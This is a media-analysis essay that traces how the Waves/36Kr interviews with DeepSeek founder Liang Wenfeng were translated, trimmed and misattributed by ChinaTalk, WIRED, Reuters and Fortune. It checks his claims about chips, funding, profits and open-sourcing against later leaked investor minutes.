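Analysts can sometimes find separate testimony elsewhere in the Chinese press. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises a report carried by 36Kr in July 2025 that Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, was closing its operations in China and cutting 80% of its staff there. ChinaTalk's guide recommends an article in another outlet, AIstory, in which a Manus intern recounts the company's sudden move to Singapore. An intern could confirm that colleagues had left and offices had closed, but confirming the 80% figure would require a statement from Manus or someone with access to the staff list.

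36Kr articles that reach English-language readers can also repeat news that first appeared outside China. The only 36Kr item in ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) is about President Trump's announcement that Nvidia could export its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue for the US government. Readers are unlikely to credit 36Kr with that story, because the announcement was public and American, but they could much more easily make that mistake with a rumour about a private company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a 36Kr item about an American lab names a foreign newspaper as its source, the newspaper is the one to cite, and 36Kr's version is useful mainly as a record of what Chinese readers were told.

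## The DeepSeek interviews and their effect on Western views

The 36Kr articles best known abroad are two interviews of Liang Wenfeng by Yu Lili of Waves. The first appeared on 23 May 2023, the month Liang's hedge fund named its new AI company DeepSeek. Waves billed it as his first public interview in more than ten years in business. The second appeared on 17 July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model had started a price war in China. Liang said little else in public before January 2025, when DeepSeek upset the American stock market and foreign reporters needed information about him.

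### What Liang told Waves

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked Liang why a hedge fund wanted to build large AI models. Liang answered that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, and that language models were probably a necessary step. He described the motive as curiosity and said that if he had to find a commercial reason, he probably couldn't. He said DeepSeek would share most of its results and hire for ability rather than experience, as High-Flyer did. Recent graduates filled most of High-Flyer's core technical jobs.

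Liang also said he had been talking to outside investors. He said venture capital firms wanted products and a quick exit, so a company that put research first would struggle to get their money.

By the second interview, DeepSeek had released V2, which cost one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Waves put this at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said the price left a small profit and that he was surprised when larger companies matched it. He expected AGI in two, five or ten years. He said DeepSeek would not go closed source, so outsiders could still download its models. Nobody on the V2 team, he said, had come back from overseas. He estimated that China's best labs might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. When Yu asked about fundraising, Liang said he had no short-term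 plans, and that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

### How the interviews became a main source

ChinaTalk translated the second interview in late 2024. Its post, *Deepseek*, introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch", and people were reading the translation before the stock market reacted to DeepSeek. ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (31 December 2024) quoted from the translation's introduction. A translator who signs as Cosmia Nebula translated both interviews into English.

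DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17%, as Fortune (2025) reported, because such a cheap model raised doubts about the hundreds of billions of dollars that others planned to spend on AI. WIRED, Reuters and Fortune all tried to reach DeepSeek and got no answer, so they relied on the Waves interviews. Reuters called these "two rare media interviews" in a profile of 28 January, which the broker Fidelity republished as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

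WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* drew on both interviews. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) linked to it on 25 January, so it came out before the crash. It quoted Liang's remark that most people, when young, can devote themselves to a mission "without utilitarian considerations", and presented this as his case for giving unprofitable research to students. That reading is plausible, but Liang was answering Yu's question about whether curiosity-driven madness can last forever, and he didn't mention students or hiring in his answer.

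Reuters quoted Liang as saying that a company that practises open source "will have soft power". A forum's copy of the Chinese text by 暗涌 (Waves) has 文化的吸引力, "cultural attraction". Liang had just described the pride engineers feel when others follow their work, so he probably meant that openness attracts engineers. "Soft power" (软实力 in Chinese) usually refers to a country's influence, so the translation made a remark about company culture sound like one about diplomacy.

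Fortune used the interviews in three articles within five days. Fortune said the first article took the text of the 2024 interview from a republication by the China Academy. Two days later, Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, credited one quotation to 36Kr and another to "Chinese media outlet Waves". Both quotations came from the same reporter, but readers would assume they came from two independent sources.

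The third article, by Fortune (2025), used Liang's 2023 answer on hiring to portray him as an unorthodox boss who looks to "Gen Z and humanities majors". Neither interview mentions humanities majors. Yu had asked whether Liang would poach researchers from foreign labs such as OpenAI, and his answer in Chinese ends by saying that China has plenty of suitable candidates.

Even ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dated the second interview to November 2024, four months too late, perhaps because ChinaTalk published its own translation around then.

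### Where the translations differ

ChinaTalk and Cosmia Nebula agree on most of the 2024 interview. They differ on these three passages.

| Chinese text | ChinaTalk | Cosmia Nebula | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 国内最好的水平和国外最好的相比 (China's best compared with the best abroad) | China's best against "the best international levels" | "compared to the best domestic or foreign level" | ChinaTalk |
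| 是非观 before 利害观 | "right and wrong" before "profits and losses" | "true and false" before "cost and benefit" | ChinaTalk, though 是非 can mean either |
| 并没有什么高深莫测的奇才 (there are no unfathomable geniuses) | "There are no wizards" | "There weren't a lot of deep wizards" | ChinaTalk |

The first passage matters most to anyone comparing Chinese and American labs. Liang was admitting that China was behind, but readers of Cosmia Nebula's version can't tell which side was behind. The second passage is Waves' description of Liang, so it is not evidence of how he sees himself.

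Yu told Liang that some people called DeepSeek the industry's catfish (鲶鱼). ChinaTalk's translator took this as a likely reference to a television series. Cosmia Nebula's translation does better, linking to the "catfish effect", the idea that one aggressive newcomer makes everyone else livelier. A third translation, on MR Online, replaces the metaphor with "disruptor", which keeps the meaning.

In describing the V2 team, Liang listed new graduates, people a few years out of university, and fourth- and fifth-year doctoral students working as interns (实习生). Both English translations omit the word "interns."

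### What Jack Clark actually wrote

Waves quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as an admirer of DeepSeek. Clark (2024) did call V2 "a really good model" in *Import AI 372*, but the remark Waves used was about engineers who know CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult software for programming its chips. DeepSeek had written custom CUDA code, and Clark joked that it must have hired "some of those inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA".

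In Chinese, Clark's remark became 雇佣了一批高深莫测的奇才, or "hired a group of unfathomable geniuses". Without the mention of CUDA, a joke about chip programmers read as a judgment of DeepSeek's staff. ChinaTalk's introduction translated the Chinese back into English as "a group of unfathomable geniuses", but later in the article, where Yu puts the remark to Liang, ChinaTalk uses Clark's original phrase, "inscrutable wizards". Readers who don't know this history would think Clark had praised DeepSeek in two separate remarks.

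Clark's prediction also became stronger in translation. He wrote that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it was for electric cars and drones. Waves rendered this as 不容忽视的力量 (a force that cannot be ignored), which ChinaTalk translated into English as "a force to be reckoned with".

Cosmia Nebula found Clark's newsletter, restored his words and linked to them. Translators should do this with quotations, but it means readers of that version can't tell that Waves had trimmed this one. The same happened with praise from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose analyst had called the V2 paper probably the year's best "in terms of information and details shared", of which Waves kept only "best".

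When Liang replied that there were no geniuses, he was denying something Clark hadn't claimed. WIRED still titled its section on his staff "A Young Group of Geniuses Eager to Prove Themselves".

### The 10,000 chips

The most repeated number from the interviews, about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in High-Flyer's second supercomputer, comes from Waves' 2023 introduction, not from Liang. Yu then asked Liang why he had stockpiled 10,000 GPUs (chips used to train AI). Liang described gradual growth from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, without naming the chip model. Wikipedia's article on Liang nevertheless attributes the A100 figure to him. The figure may well be right, since he answered another question about High-Flyer's A100s without objecting, but it should be attributed to Waves.

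WIRED first printed the number as 10,000 H100s, a newer and much faster chip, and corrected it on 27 January. ChinaTalk compared the number with a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. ChinaTalk called this "orders of magnitude more compute power", which overstates even Patel's guess. An H100 does training arithmetic about three times as fast as an A100, so 50,000 H100s would provide roughly sixteen times the power of 10,000 A100s, or one order of magnitude more.

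By late January, Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, had alleged that DeepSeek was using advanced chips in breach of US export rules, Lazarus reported. At a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors on 26 January, a participant said Wang's figure of 50,000 chips was definitely wrong. According to the summary that Schneider and colleagues translated, DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, and had bought no chips in violation of the rules. The summary cites "public information" for the numbers, so the 10,000 could be a repeat of Waves' figure.

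Better evidence emerged in July 2026, when minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked. The copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. In the minutes, Liang says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If he was right, DeepSeek is very unlikely to have owned 50,000 Hoppers in early 2025. But the minutes weaken the claim that it avoided banned chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that the company can "acquire some noncompliant chips", though this doesn't show what it had bought by January 2025.

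### Which of Liang's statements held up

DeepSeek has so far kept its open-source promise. ChinaTalk noted in August 2026 that DeepSeek had released every model since R1, including April's V4, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. In the Gelonghui minutes, Liang says DeepSeek's strongest model will "probably" be open too, which is a little less firm than his flat refusal in 2024 to go closed source.

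His statement on fundraising was also true as he made it, but ChinaTalk's introduction shortened "no plans in the short term" to "no plans to fundraise". Readers who remembered that version would not have expected DeepSeek to close its first outside round in June 2026, worth about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had put in around 20 billion yuan himself. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* described a round of nearly $16 billion, with powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

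The 2023 interview makes Liang's later decision to take outside money look less like a change of mind. He was already talking to possible funders then, but disliked what venture capital firms wanted in return. By June 2026 he could take outside money and still be the largest investor in the round.

In July 2024, Liang said DeepSeek's prices left a small profit. That may have been true of V2, since running costs could have fallen afterwards, but it doesn't describe the later prices. In the minutes, he says that DeepSeek sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he equates to a sixfold profit. ChinaTalk also cites DeepSeek's own analysis from February 2025, which put the margin on R1 at 545%. These figures leave out research costs.

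Waves' own 2024 statement that DeepSeek "is profitable" needs even more care, because it most likely described the profit on each sale. According to the minutes, Liang told investors that $1 billion in AI revenue would probably make the company's cash flow positive again, so in 2026 DeepSeek as a whole was still spending more than it earned.

The claim about a home-grown team covered only V2. WIRED extended it to DeepSeek's young researchers in general, describing them as "almost entirely educated in China". People at the January 2025 meeting also said that most of the team had graduated from Chinese universities, but they could have read the same interview. Checking the claim properly would require tracing where the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers studied and worked.

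Liang has been most consistent about AGI. In May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent, according to a source quoted by Jiang.

### One quotation for both sides of the chip debate

Liang's remark that chips, not money, were the problem soon became part of the debate over American export controls. WIRED translated 禁运 (embargo) as "export control", the term used in Washington, and left out that he was answering a question about fundraising. It placed the quotation in a section called "Innovation Born out of a Crisis", on how the shortage had pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient methods. The article ended by suggesting that DeepSeek's success could pose a problem for the controls.

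Supporters of the controls could use the same sentence, since in it the founder of a leading Chinese lab said the controls hurt. They could also cite his estimate that Chinese labs needed four times the computing power, which made each missing chip a greater loss. It is unclear how often they quoted him.

The leaked minutes offer new material to both supporters and opponents of the export controls. Liang says that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as the largest Chinese ones, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even with the whole 50 billion yuan. He blames both the chip shortage and China's lower capital spending, so money had become part of the problem after all. Opponents of the controls would prefer the passage in the Gelonghui text where Liang argues that Chinese chips would have struggled to replace Nvidia's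 in a normal market, but that the ban left everyone with no choice. His audience had money to invest, so he had a reason to present chips and capital as the main things DeepSeek lacked.

### A useful correction or a flattering portrait

The interviews changed some minds. In a comment under ChinaTalk's translation, a former guest recalled saying in October 2023 that Chinese entrepreneurs didn't seem very motivated to build world-leading models. Liang's talk of AGI, and of hiring people who cared more about hard problems than money, suggested to this reader that the culture had shifted. This is only one reader's account, though the reader already followed the subject. Clark had already seen from V2's technical paper that China had capable teams, but the paper didn't explain what Liang wanted or how he ran the company.

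The first objection to the interviews is to Waves' introductions. The 2024 one calls Liang a "technological idealist" and cites unnamed industry insiders and DeepSeek's own researchers on his "terrifying ability to learn". It quotes no critics. Yu asked some hard questions, such as whether High-Flyer was talking up AI to promote its other business, and how a company could protect inventions it gave away. But Yu never asked about censorship of Chinese models, or for proof of DeepSeek's costs.

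Some of this tone carried over into English. Lazarus has a section headed "Curiosity rather than cash", and WIRED also put curiosity first in its account of Liang's motives. But Lazarus also reported doubts about DeepSeek's training costs and chips, and an OpenAI investigation into whether DeepSeek had trained on its model. The interviews seem to have influenced Western readers' opinions of Liang much more than their trust in his company's technical claims. Investors sold Nvidia because of DeepSeek's model and its price, and would have done so even if Liang had never spoken to Waves.

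The portrait may be largely accurate. Liang's investment of 20 billion yuan of his own money is stronger evidence of conviction than anything he told Yu, although it also helps him keep control. In the leaked minutes he sounds much as he did in public, and ChinaTalk judged him sincere. But a founder's unusual mission can also appeal to investors. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting; they were also absent from both Waves interviews.
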